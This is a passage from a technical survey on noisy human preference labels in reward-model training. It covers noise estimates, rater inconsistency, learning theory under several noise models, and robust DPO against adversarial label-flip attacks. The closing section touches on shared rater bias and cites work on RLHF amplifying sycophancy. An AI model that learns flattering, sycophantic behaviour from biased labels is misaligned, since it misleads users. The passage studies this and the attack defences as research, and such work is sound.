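Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset, shuffling the order each time, and averaged the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. In about 25% of the training comparisons, the rejected response had the higher average score. This method is close to Angluin and Laird's way of estimating an unknown noise rate and, like theirs, misses any mistake that the raters share and the models learn. It can also count labels as noise when they aren't wrong, because the models may disagree with a label when the two responses are nearly tied.

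To check the scores, the team had GPT-4 relabel a held-out set. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the 500 labels that the reward models supported most strongly, 16.4% of the 500 they contradicted most strongly, and 54.4% of those with a score gap near zero. The strongly contradicted labels therefore look like mistakes, and the labels with a gap near zero look random. Training separate models on each tenth of the data gave similar results. Models trained on the two most contradicted tenths did worse than chance on held-out labels, and models trained on the next two did about as well as chance.

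Yeh and colleagues used eight of RewardBench's top-ranked reward models, which are less likely to have learned this dataset's quirks. At most three of the eight matched the human label in 25.8% of comparisons, and none did in only 7.1%.

When the three annotators reviewed samples from each group, they found clear mistakes mainly where all eight models disagreed with the original label. In one example, a user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities. The original rater preferred a response that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the unreliability in this group to such mistakes. If that share holds for the whole group, these mistakes make up roughly 4.5% of the dataset, and any mistakes in the other groups would add to that figure.

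Much of the remaining conflict came from comparisons in which neither response was good. At most three of the eight models supported the human label in 39% of harmlessness comparisons, but only 21% of helpfulness comparisons. In many of the harmlessness comparisons, both responses were bad (for example, both might explain how to cheat in an exam), but the original raters still had to choose one.

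*RLTHF* (2025) offers indirect evidence that many of the contradicted labels are wrong. The researchers reversed the 25% of helpful-harmless labels that a model disagreed with and trained a policy on the result. That policy's win rate against the starting model was 55.7%, compared with 51.0% for a policy trained on the original labels. On a dataset of summaries, reversing 20% of labels raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%. If the gain on the helpful-harmless data came from corrected labels, more than half of the reversals were probably right, which would mean at least 12.5% of the original labels were wrong.

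Pan and colleagues give estimates that are higher and vary much more across datasets. They put the noise at 39.0% in the helpful-harmless data, 47.8% in the SHP dataset and 3.6% in HelpSteer. If 39% of the helpful-harmless labels were flipped at random, even a perfect model would match only 61% of new labels on average. But a policy that Yeh and colleagues trained on the original data matched 72% of the labels in its test set. Either the estimate is too high, or many of the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

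The same 72% casts doubt on the idea that random errors alone explain Anthropic's agreement figure. A model trained on the crowd workers' labels predicted those labels better than Anthropic's researchers did. Independent errors could produce this result only if the researchers were themselves wrong at least a fifth of the time. Otherwise, the crowd workers had habits in common that the researchers didn't share. The two figures probably come from different sets of comparisons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

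*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that as experimenters flipped more labels, reward models lost confidence faster on the helpful-harmless data than on some other datasets. The paper suggests that the helpful-harmless data may have been noisier to begin with. It also notes that the data contain many more pairs of similar responses, which could have the same effect even if the annotators made no mistakes.

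### Asking people to judge again

The most direct check is to have new people judge a random sample. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports such a check on 100 random comparisons from the helpful half of the dataset. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, saw the responses in shuffled order without knowing the original labels, and chose the more helpful and honest response or declared a tie. They judged 13 comparisons mislabelled, 69 correctly labelled and 18 tied.

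That 13% is lower than the figures from reward models, but an appendix to the same paper reports a second random sample, drawn for another experiment. In that sample, the annotators found 33 mislabelled, 59 correct and 8 tied. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand times, so the two samples probably came from data of different quality. The noise rate may therefore vary even within one half of one dataset.

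"Mislabelled" here means that the new annotators disagreed with the original rater, but new annotators make mistakes too. Excluding ties, they disagreed with 16% of labels in the first sample and 36% in the second. If they erred as often as the original raters, the noise rates would be about 9% and 23% by the agreement formula.

Min and colleagues were mainly testing whether influence functions can find bad labels. An influence function estimates how much each training label raises or lowers a model's error on a small trusted set. When the trusted set favoured concise answers, the annotators judged that 47 of the 100 labels estimated to be most harmful were wrong. The method finds errors, but this doesn't show that the errors had a common cause, because a search for labels that conflict with trusted ones would also find random flips.

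### Asking the same person twice

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether raters agree with themselves, using two datasets in which the same person rated similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain scores for single items, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. The difference matters because a rater who scores more harshly on one day than another could still rank any two responses the same way on both days.

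The team matched items by computing a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

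These rates overstate how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, and the rater might have scored one higher because it was better. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that the researchers expected to change the score. Those four pairs account for about two-thirds of the 240 inconsistencies.

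The clearest cases are 44 in PRISM where one person scored the same model's identical response to an identical prompt differently, by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four kinds:

- In 25 cases they saw a non-attitude, meaning an answer from someone with no real opinion. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other.
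- Four were measurement artefacts, where the rater seems to have misread the task. A model that merely repeated the user's question back scored 47 and then 1.
- One was a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled, about a model that agreed with a political statement.

The classification depends on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly care about. They assumed that nobody has preferences about greetings, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. A careless click would produce the same kind of inconsistency. They classified only the inconsistent cases, so the 57% labeled non-attitudes is a share of those cases, not of all ratings.

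### Is the inconsistency systematic?

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the inconsistency as systematic and biased in one direction. If they are right, more labels will not average it away.

PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings, but the average changes only if raters shift in the same direction. On two prompts about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters moved by more than 30 points, but the averages differed by only 1.1 because the shifts cancelled out. On two questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, the averages were identical. Only the third pair, about sabotaging a nuclear reactor, showed a shared shift, with averages of 79.6 and 64.7. A follow-up survey of 15 people found a statistically significant shift on one of two prompt pairs.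 Wording can evidently shift raters in a common direction, but five tests are too few to show how often.

Their claim about direction uses a different measure. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the variance of the rater's scores across all prompts on that theme by the variance expected from a random set of the same rater's scores. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. For 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

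However, prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 100 to every prompt about self-harm counts as perfectly consistent, while someone who gives 40 to a request for safety advice and 100 to a request for a method counts as less consistent. Some of the link between consistency and high harm scores may therefore come from how consistency is measured.

The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues draw five raters at a time and call a prompt harmful if most of them score it above 50. Using only the more consistent raters changes the label of 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changes 11. They don't explain there how these counts relate to the 18.6%, and they give no figure for removing half the raters at random, which would also change the label in some close cases. They leave open whether filtering would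 improve a reward model.

Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that people often give different scores to the same thing, and that this isn't confined to a few bad raters. Age, education, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in how consistent raters were. Most raters were still more consistent within a theme than the random baseline, so their answers weren't arbitrary.

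### Four things that look like noise

A label can contradict the expected answer for at least four reasons, and a single noise rate lumps them together.

| Reason | If the same rater judges again | If other raters judge | True preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Usually corrects it | Mostly disagree with it | Exists |
| Indifference | May go either way | Split about evenly | A tie |
| Different values | Gives the same answer | Split in a stable way | One for each person or group |
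| No settled preference | May change with wording or mood | May change too | Disputed |

Agreement rates can't distinguish between mistakes, ties and real differences in preference. Two annotators would agree 73% of the time if everyone shared the same preferences but mislabeled 16% of comparisons. The rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes but 54% of comparisons were exact ties, or if every comparison divided the population, with 84% firmly on one side and 16% on the other. A learner should correct for the errors in the first case, but the second has no errors to correct, and in the third the apparent errors are the minority's real preferences.

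The limited evidence suggests that labelling mistakes are the smaller part of disagreement. Yeh and colleagues examined comparisons on which their three annotators disagreed and attributed only 2% of the disagreement to mislabelling, 37% to different thresholds for what counts as good enough, 29% to different criteria, and 28% to taste. Indifference also seems common, since Min and colleagues' annotators declared 18 and 8 ties per 100 comparisons.

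Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to take such mixtures apart. They write the error in a label as

error = β + ρ + σ,

where β depends on the item, ρ on the rater's lasting tendencies and σ on the occasion, such as a moment of distraction. Repeated labels from one rater reveal σ, and labels from several raters reveal ρ. If both average zero across raters, collecting more raters removes them but leaves β, the error that everybody tends to make on that item. Repetition alone can't expose β, because all the raters are wrong together. The team found evidence of every component in a dataset where people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Nobody can assume the same proportions for preferences between chatbot responses.

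### Does a true preference exist?

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as error. If a user asks what to do on holiday, and one response suggests shopping while the other suggests a zoo, raters will choose according to their hobbies. Supporters of pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with differing values, treat this disagreement as information about a population. They propose reward models that predict the full range of opinion or adapt to each user. Chew and colleagues include a second version of their framework that assumes a separate ground truth for each rater. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* warns that averaging experts' judgements on questions like boundaries in mental-health care produces labels that reflect no expert's view.

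Ghafouri and colleagues reply that pluralists still assume people have preferences to represent. They cite research from 1964 in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers on some issues. In later experiments, people chose one option over another and then rated the rejected option higher. If one person's answers are split 60–40 depending on the day, modeling this as a 60–40 split in the population misdescribes that person.

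The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that engineers can reasonably train on it. They object when the choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order in which the responses appeared. They also concede that people probably have stable preferences in the many comparisons where one response is clearly better. Asking raters the same question again won't reveal that one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", because each will answer consistently.

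For PAC learning, the pluralist view suggests defining the true preference as whatever most people in the population would choose. The noise rate on a comparison is then the minority's share, which is below one half unless the vote is tied, and the errors are independent if a new, randomly chosen person supplies each label. Two of Angluin and Laird's assumptions therefore hold almost by definition. Their assumption of a constant noise rate fails, because the minority might be 2% on one comparison and 45% on the next. A successful learner also recovers only the majority's answer, so any mistake that most people make becomes part of the target.

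## What happens when errors fall more heavily on some comparisons?

Angluin and Laird gave an example of how uneven errors can mislead a learner. Applied to preferences, suppose there are two kinds of comparison, a and b, and the first response is better in both. Kind a makes up 10% of comparisons, and raters get 60% of those wrong. Kind b makes up the other 90%, and raters get 48% wrong. The average noise rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 49.2%, which is below one half.

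The correct rule disagrees with every wrong label, or 49.2% of all labels. A rule that is right about b and wrong about a disagrees with the 40% of labels on a that are correct and the 48% of labels on b that are wrong, so its overall rate is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will tend to pick this second rule, although it is wrong on 10% of comparisons.

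Collecting more labels makes the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule. After 1,000 labels, the correct rule has about a 2% chance of matching more labels than the wrong one. After 10,000, the chance is less than one in a billion. If the errors had been spread evenly at the same average rate, the correct rule would eventually have matched more labels.

### Why the average rate is not enough

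Let η(x) be the noise rate on comparison x, f the target and h any other rule. Where h and f give the same answer, a label counts against both or neither. Where they differ, h disagrees with the label if the label is right, which has probability 1 − η(x), and f disagrees if it is wrong, which has probability η(x). So

P(h disagrees with a label) − P(f disagrees with a label) = E[(1 − 2η(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ f(x)}],

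where 1{h(x) ≠ f(x)} is 1 if the rules differ on x and 0 if they agree. If η(x) is the same everywhere, this reduces to the earlier identity. In the two-kind example it gives 0.1 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.02, the gap between 47.2% and 49.2%.

Each comparison on which h is wrong therefore counts against it with weight 1 − 2η(x). The weight is 1 if raters never err, 0 if they are guessing, and negative if they are wrong more than half the time. A rule therefore fits the labels better if it is wrong wherever raters are usually wrong, and this can happen on many comparisons even when the average error rate is low. If that average is 10%, raters could be wrong slightly more than half the time on just under 20% of comparisons and never wrong on the rest. If the class is rich enough, the best-fitting rule would then err on nearly 20% of comparisons, almost twice the average noise rate.

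Angluin and Laird point out that finding the best-fitting rule is the right goal for some purposes. Vapnik, who had studied noise rates that depend on the example, wanted the rule that best predicts the labels. The 47.2% rule is better for predicting what raters will click, and is worse only for recovering the true preference.

### A ceiling on every comparison

The problem disappears if η(x) stays at or below some fixed η < ½ on every comparison. Learning theorists call this condition Massart noise. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, motivates it with the example of human experts who find some items harder to label than others. Every weight in the identity is then at least 1 − 2η, so the expected disagreement rate of a rule with error above ε exceeds the target's by at least ε(1 − 2η). If the target is in the class, it will have the lowest disagreement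 rate in the long run.

The conflict-counting argument for random errors also holds when error rates vary, with η as the maximum. Lower rates make a bad rule less likely to come out ahead of the target, so the same formula still gives enough labels. Diochnos also considers an adversary who gets a chance to flip each label with probability η and can decide whether to do so after seeing the earlier examples. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements is no harder under this adversary than under random noise.

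*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) attributes the favourable 1/ε in such formulas to a variance bound. If the noise is capped, a rule that is nearly as good as the target must rarely differ from it. The difference in how often the two disagree with the labels therefore varies little, so a modest sample is enough to measure it.

The sample size depends on the ceiling on the error rate across comparisons. Raising that ceiling from 30% to 45% multiplies the number of labels needed by 16, even if raters are nearly always right on most comparisons. The learner can't infer the ceiling from the labels, because the lowest disagreement rate in the class now estimates the average of η(x), the error rate on comparison x. An average of 10% could mean a constant 10%, or 45% on about 22% of comparisons and zero on the others.

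Exempting a few comparisons from the ceiling on the noise rate does limited harm. This matters because Bradley–Terry raters choose almost at random near a tie. Suppose the noise rate is at most 30% except on 2% of comparisons, where it can be anything up to one half. A rule with 5% error must still conflict with the target on ordinary comparisons that make up at least 3% of the total, so it disagrees with the labels at least 0.03 × 0.4 = 1.2 percentage points more often than the target does. If the 30% ceiling held everywhere, that gap would be at least 2 points, so the exceptions mean the learner needs about three times as many labels. If near ties made up 5% or more of comparisons, a rule could be wrong on all of them and disagree with the labels only slightly more often than the target does.

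### Why the search becomes harder

These guarantees assume the learner can find the rule with the fewest disagreements. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) proves an error bound for any class of yes-or-no rules under Massart noise, even if the target rule changes slowly, but its general method doesn't run in polynomial time either.

When noise is random, Kearns's method avoids this problem by correcting averages for the known effect of the flips. In the earlier example, 54% of labels favoured the longer response, so a constant noise rate of 30% meant that the longer response was truly better in 60% of comparisons. If 30% is only the maximum rate, the true proportion could be anywhere from 34%, if raters make errors only where the shorter response is better, to 77%, if they make errors only where the longer one is better.

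For a long time nobody knew how to do without the correction, even in very easy cases. Suppose the rules to be learned output yes if at least one feature from a hidden set is present, and the ceiling is 1%. It was an open question whether an efficient learner could reach even 49% error, barely better than guessing. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) showed that one could. Its algorithm learns half-spaces, the flat-boundary rules to which Ge and colleagues reduced linear rewards.

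They also proved that when learning a half-space with Massart noise, no convex loss guarantees a rule better than chance, even with a clear margin around the boundary. Engineers would normally minimize a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, instead of the count of disagreements, because every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum. With random classification noise and a clear margin, minimizing a suitable convex loss does lead to the target.

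Xing's example with three responses, described earlier, is a mild case of this failure. No comparison had a noise rate above 40%, but the logistic loss still ranked the second-best response first.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) bounds the excess disagreements for a class that contains every possible function. If the loss is within t of its minimum, the excess disagreements are at most on the order of √t, and under Massart noise this improves to the order of t once t is small enough. No reward model is that flexible, however large its network, because it must give each response a single score, and no three scores can reproduce the majorities in Xing's example.

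Diakonikolas and colleagues get round the obstacle by trusting a convex loss only in places. In preference terms, their loss charges a trial reward function (1 − λ) times the reward gap for each label it contradicts and credits it with λ times the gap for each label it matches, where λ is set just above the noise ceiling. If the trial function contradicts a fraction e of the labels on some comparison, its average loss there is

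(e − λ) × (reward gap).

The target contradicts at most a fraction η of the labels on any comparison, so its loss is negative on every comparison, and the function that minimizes total loss must have a negative total too. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for such a function, there is some threshold above which it contradicts no more than about η of the labels. The algorithm finds that threshold, uses the function to decide every comparison whose gap exceeds it, and repeats with a new function on the remaining comparisons.

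The output is a list of reward functions, each with its own threshold. The first function whose scores for two responses differ by at least its threshold determines which one is preferred. Such a list may not rank responses consistently. Suppose the first function scores A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2 and has a threshold of 2, while the second scores them as 2, 1 and 0. The first function ranks C above A, but its gaps for the other two pairs are too small, so the second function decides those and ranks A above B and B above C. No single reward model could represent these preferences, so a policy would have no score to optimise.

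The accuracy guarantee is weaker as well. The learned rule disagrees with at most η + ε of the labels, so its error against the target can be as high as 2η + ε. If the noise ceiling η is 10%, that is 20% plus ε, whereas a search with unlimited computing time could bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. The efficient method also needs many more labels. In the version with a margin, the number grows with 1/ε⁵, so halving ε multiplies it by 32. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) later brought the number of labels close to the minimum for an efficient method.

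Diakonikolas and colleagues suspected that no efficient algorithm could improve much on an error of η. Later researchers proved hardness results of this kind, some for statistical-query algorithms and others under cryptographic assumptions.

Those obstacles depend on allowing any distribution of comparisons. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (Diakonikolas and Tzamos, 2021) assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, which is bell-shaped in every direction. The running time then depends on how rare the target's less common answer is. For preferences, both answers are equally common because swapping the two responses reverses the answer, so the running time is polynomial for a fixed noise ceiling. Nobody has shown that differences between real responses look Gaussian, but the result suggests that the worst cases may be unusual.

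### When no available reward model is right

The discussion so far has assumed that the class contains the target, but reward models for open-ended text probably never match true preferences exactly. When no rule in the class is an exact match, the most accurate rule still has the fewest disagreements with the noisy labels if the noise rate is constant, but a less accurate rule can have fewer if the rate varies across comparisons.

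Suppose raters are always right on half of the comparisons and wrong 40% of the time on the other half. One reward model misorders 10% of all comparisons, all in the reliable half. Another misorders 20%, all in the unreliable half. Misordering a comparison raises the chance of disagreeing with its label by 1 in the reliable half, but only by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the unreliable half. The first model's errors therefore raise its overall disagreement rate by 0.10 × 1 = 10 percentage points, and the second model's by only 0.20 × 0.2 = 4. A learner that minimizes disagreement picks the second model, which has twice the error rate, although no comparison has a noise rate above one half.

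If the best available rule has error d, the learner's error may be as high as d/(1 − 2η), which is 2.5 times d when the noise ceiling η is 30% and 5 times d when it is 40%. The theorem of Muslimani and colleagues on unevenly noisy labels, described earlier, assumes that d is zero.

Whether the trade is bad depends on why the raters were unreliable. If the responses were nearly equal, the second model is less accurate where accuracy matters least. The trade is worse if the raters were struggling to check a proof or a medical claim, because the model is then wrong about the things they needed help with.

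### Errors with no known pattern

Agnostic learning makes no assumptions about the labels. The learner tries to match them almost as often as the best rule in the class does, and with enough labels it will succeed by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them.

This guarantee is about labels, but it also limits how far the learned rule can be from true preferences. Suppose the target is in the class and raters are wrong on 5% of comparisons, in an unknown pattern. The target disagrees with 5% of the labels, so the learned rule disagrees with at most 5% + ε of them. The learned rule and the target can then differ on at most 10% + ε of comparisons.

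A learner's error can exceed the share of labels that are wrong. If raters are always wrong on one recognisable 5% of comparisons, a flexible learner copies their mistakes and errs on that 5%. But raters could instead be wrong half the time on 10% of comparisons. If two rules disagree only on those comparisons, the labels there are split evenly between them, so the data look the same whichever rule is correct. Either way, 5% of all labels are wrong, but a learner that picks the wrong rule has an error of 10%.

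A learner that answers at random on the disputed comparisons errs on only 5%, whichever rule is right. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that randomised answers can always reduce the error to about η, and that no method does better. Fixed rules are stuck with an error of 2η only when individual comparisons recur often. Otherwise, a fixed rule can match the randomised learner by choosing its answer to each comparison at random once and keeping it. Free-form comparisons rarely recur, so the 5% figure is probably the relevant one. The improvement is of little use for reward modelling, though, because half of the answers on the disputed comparisons are still wrong.

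Two other noise models allow the comparisons themselves to be corrupted. Under malicious noise, an adversary controls each entry in the dataset with probability η and can replace both the comparison and its label. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if η is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For ε = 5%, this limit on η is 4.76%.

In a short proof, Diochnos puts 95% of the probability on a comparison u and 5% on a comparison v, and considers two rules that agree on u and conflict on v. With probability η, the adversary chooses the example, and it always supplies v with the wrong label. The learner therefore sees v with the correct label at a rate of (1 − η) × 5% and with the wrong label at a rate of η. These rates are equal at η = 4.76%, so the data would be identical if the other rule were the target.

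Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole dataset before choosing which entries to corrupt, up to a share of about η. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, showed that this extra choice doesn't change which classes are efficiently learnable when the learner must handle any distribution D. But if D is fixed in advance, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, some classes are easy to learn with malicious noise at one rate and infeasible to learn with nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate.

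The table shows the lowest error a learner can guarantee under each model if 5% of the data is bad. The last three rows use Blanc's results, and the table omits the ε term, which shrinks with more labels.

| Assumption about the bad 5% | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips at a constant rate | As low as desired | As low as desired |
| Massart noise averaging 5% | As low as desired | As low as desired |
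| Agnostic: wrong labels in any pattern | 10% | 5% |
| Malicious: random entries replaced | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Nasty: chosen entries replaced | 10% | 7.5%, or 5% if D is known |

Although a malicious adversary can change more, the malicious figures are lower than the agnostic ones because the entries it controls are chosen at random. It can't single out the correct labels for one group of comparisons and destroy them. It can only add wrong ones.

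Knowing D improves the figure for nasty noise, and a large enough set of clean, unlabelled comparisons works as well as knowing D. Engineers generate the responses themselves, so they can usually produce such a set cheaply.

Real datasets are much noisier than this. At the often-quoted noise rate of 25% for the helpful-harmless data, the agnostic limit for fixed answers is 50% error, which coin tossing would match. These limits are worst cases. Ordinary reward models do far better than chance on held-out labels, so raters' errors can't be arranged in the most damaging way. But proving a useful guarantee at such noise rates requires an assumption about where the errors fall.

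Computation is a further obstacle. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that, for half-spaces with agnostic noise, even doing slightly better than chance is intractable in general. Blanc's algorithms are efficient if given a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements, but finding that rule is the computationally hard step.

### A limited number of flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves a guarantee for DPO that holds when at most K of N labels are flipped, even if the flips are chosen to do the most harm. The proof assumes a log-linear policy, as Chowdhury and colleagues do.

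For such a policy, flipping a label always changes its contribution to the gradient by the same vector, β times the difference between the two responses' features, throughout training. Engineers can therefore calculate in advance how much each label could influence training, without knowing whether it is wrong. The method removes the K comparisons with the greatest potential influence and trains on the rest.

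Let sⱼ be the j-th largest potential influence. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient stays within

(K·sₖ₊₁ + s₁ + … + sₖ)/N + K·sₖ₊₁/(N − K)

of the gradient that ordinary DPO would have on clean labels. The first fraction is the cost of discarding data and the second is the effect of flips among the comparisons that remain. If training stays in a bounded region, the final policy also stays close to the clean one, though how close depends on a curvature constant that can be very small.

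Without any trimming, K flips could move the gradient by at most (s₁ + … + sₖ)/N, which never exceeds the bound above. So the bound doesn't establish that trimming helps, and Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank methods. Trimming does better than the bound implies when the discarded comparisons resemble the others, because removing them hardly changes the average gradient.

The bound also doesn't change as the dataset grows if the share K/N stays constant. The guarantee holds only if engineers' guess for K is at least the true number of flips, but if they guess too high, they discard good labels.

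### Experiments with uneven noise

Uneven errors can be more or less harmful than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained three simulated robots from comparisons of their movements. A program labelled each pair correctly according to the true reward, and the team then flipped 10–40% of the labels in various patterns. They used RIME, which was designed for random flips. It discards or reverses labels to which its reward model assigns a low probability.

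The table gives the average return over five runs with 30% of labels flipped.

| Where the flips fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On pairs of similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On pairs the reward model scores most nearly equal | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On pairs that combine similarity and near-equal scores | 369 | 295 | 156 |

HalfCheetah and Quadruped did worse with every uneven pattern in the table, and Walker did no worse with any of them. The standard deviations range from 83 to 228, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The clearest result came from HalfCheetah with 40% of labels flipped, which scored 309 with random flips and 2 when the flips fell on the pairs where its reward model's predictions were least certain.

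That pattern falls outside the Massart model because the team reversed every label below a certain score gap, making the noise rate 100% on those pairs and zero on the others. The target pairs also changed as the reward model learned, so the errors stayed concentrated where it had the least evidence to counter them. A filter that flags labels the model considers improbable can't detect these errors, because a model that gives both movements the same score treats either label as equally likely.

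Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that are not designed to remove noise. Across noise types and rates, RIME failed to rank first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods performed equally well, RIME would miss first place 75% of the time by chance, so these figures show an unreliable advantage more than a general failure.

In another test, vision-language models judged pairs of images in place of the program. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, mislabelled 45.8% of pairs in a pole-balancing task. The resulting policy still scored −201 (higher is better), compared with −2,237 for random flips at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked alike, where a wrong label does little damage. A 32-billion-parameter model mislabelled only 7% of pairs, but its policy scored −158, much worse than the −22 for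 random flips at that rate. The team ran the larger models only once, so this reversal may not replicate.

### A separate noise rate for each comparison

If errors depend on visible features, a learner could try to estimate η(x) from those features. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this for DPO in *When Human Preferences Flip*, using a method called FA-DPO. Alongside the policy, they train a small logistic model that predicts the chance that a label was flipped, based on the responses' lengths, their predictability under the policy, and the gap between their implicit rewards.

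If the policy gives the observed label probability p before any flip, the loss is

−ln[(1 − η(x))·p + η(x)·(1 − p)].

If η is constant, this is the earlier approach of building the flips into the prediction. If η varies, each label's effect on training depends on its estimated flip rate. When the policy is undecided (p = 0.5), a label with an estimated flip rate of zero pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.5. The force falls to 0.3 at a flip rate of 20% and to zero at 50%, and at 80% it is 0.3 in the opposite direction. A label that is probably wrong according to the flip model therefore counts as evidence for the response the annotator rejected.

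Xu and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. They used another logistic model to decide which labels to flip, and removed pairs whose quality scores were close. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
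| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO, which corrects for a single error rate across all comparisons, helps when 10% of the labels are flipped but does worse than chance at 40%. FA-DPO does not get worse as more labels are flipped. With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of the labels flipped, FA-DPO scored 78.9%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO.

The test suited the method unusually well. Xu and colleagues used one logistic model to produce the flips and another to detect them. They made detection harder by giving FA-DPO only length, while the flips could also depend on other features, but length was still one of the causes. They also flipped every label whose predicted flip probability exceeded 80%. A learner that found this pattern could undo the flips almost exactly, but human errors are unlikely to be so regular.

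Xu and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the right policy if the flip probabilities are correct, and that their model of the flip probabilities converges to the right values if the policy already predicts true preferences correctly. Neither theorem covers actual training, in which both start out wrong and each learns from the other.

In their experiments with 20% of labels flipped in a second dataset, accuracy was 97–99% when they first trained the flip model on the policy's early predictions, and 77–85% when they skipped that step. Those early predictions are a useful guide if the policy learns true preferences before it learns the errors. But if most raters favour longer answers, the policy may learn that preference first, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell whether it is an error.

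## What does a reward model learn when raters share a mistake?

If most raters favour longer answers, a reward model trained on their labels will favour them too. This is a mistake only if people don't truly prefer longer answers, and the labels can't show whether they do, because raters with a bias towards length can produce exactly the same labels as raters who value length for good reason.

### Two worlds with the same labels

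Give each response a quality q and a length ℓ. In one possible world, people truly care only about quality, but length sways them when they act as raters. Each extra unit of length affects their choices as much as b units of quality would. If they otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(q(A) − q(B) + b[ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)]).

In another world, people value both quality and length, and an extra unit of length is worth b units of quality to them. The true reward is q + bℓ, the raters are unbiased, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the same formula for P.

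Every set of labels is therefore equally likely in both worlds, so a learner that uses only labels has the same chance of producing any given reward model in either. Suppose the true orderings in the two worlds conflict on a fraction d of comparisons. Any reward model orders each of those comparisons correctly in one world and incorrectly in the other, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to at least d, and at least one of them is d/2 or more. If d is 20%, then in at least one of the worlds the learner has at least a 50% chance of producing a reward model that misorders 10% or more of all comparisons.

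This argument holds for any number of labels. Extra labels, including repeated labels on the same comparison, only make the estimate of P more precise, and P is the same in both worlds.

Angluin and Laird's assumption that raters are right more often than not holds if people truly value length. If raters favor length by mistake, the assumption fails wherever that bias outweighs a difference in quality.

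### Wrong wherever the majority is wrong

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what a reward model would learn from unlimited labels if it could give any response any score. If the raters' choice probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry formula for some set of scores, the learned reward reproduces those probabilities exactly, including the effect of any bias.

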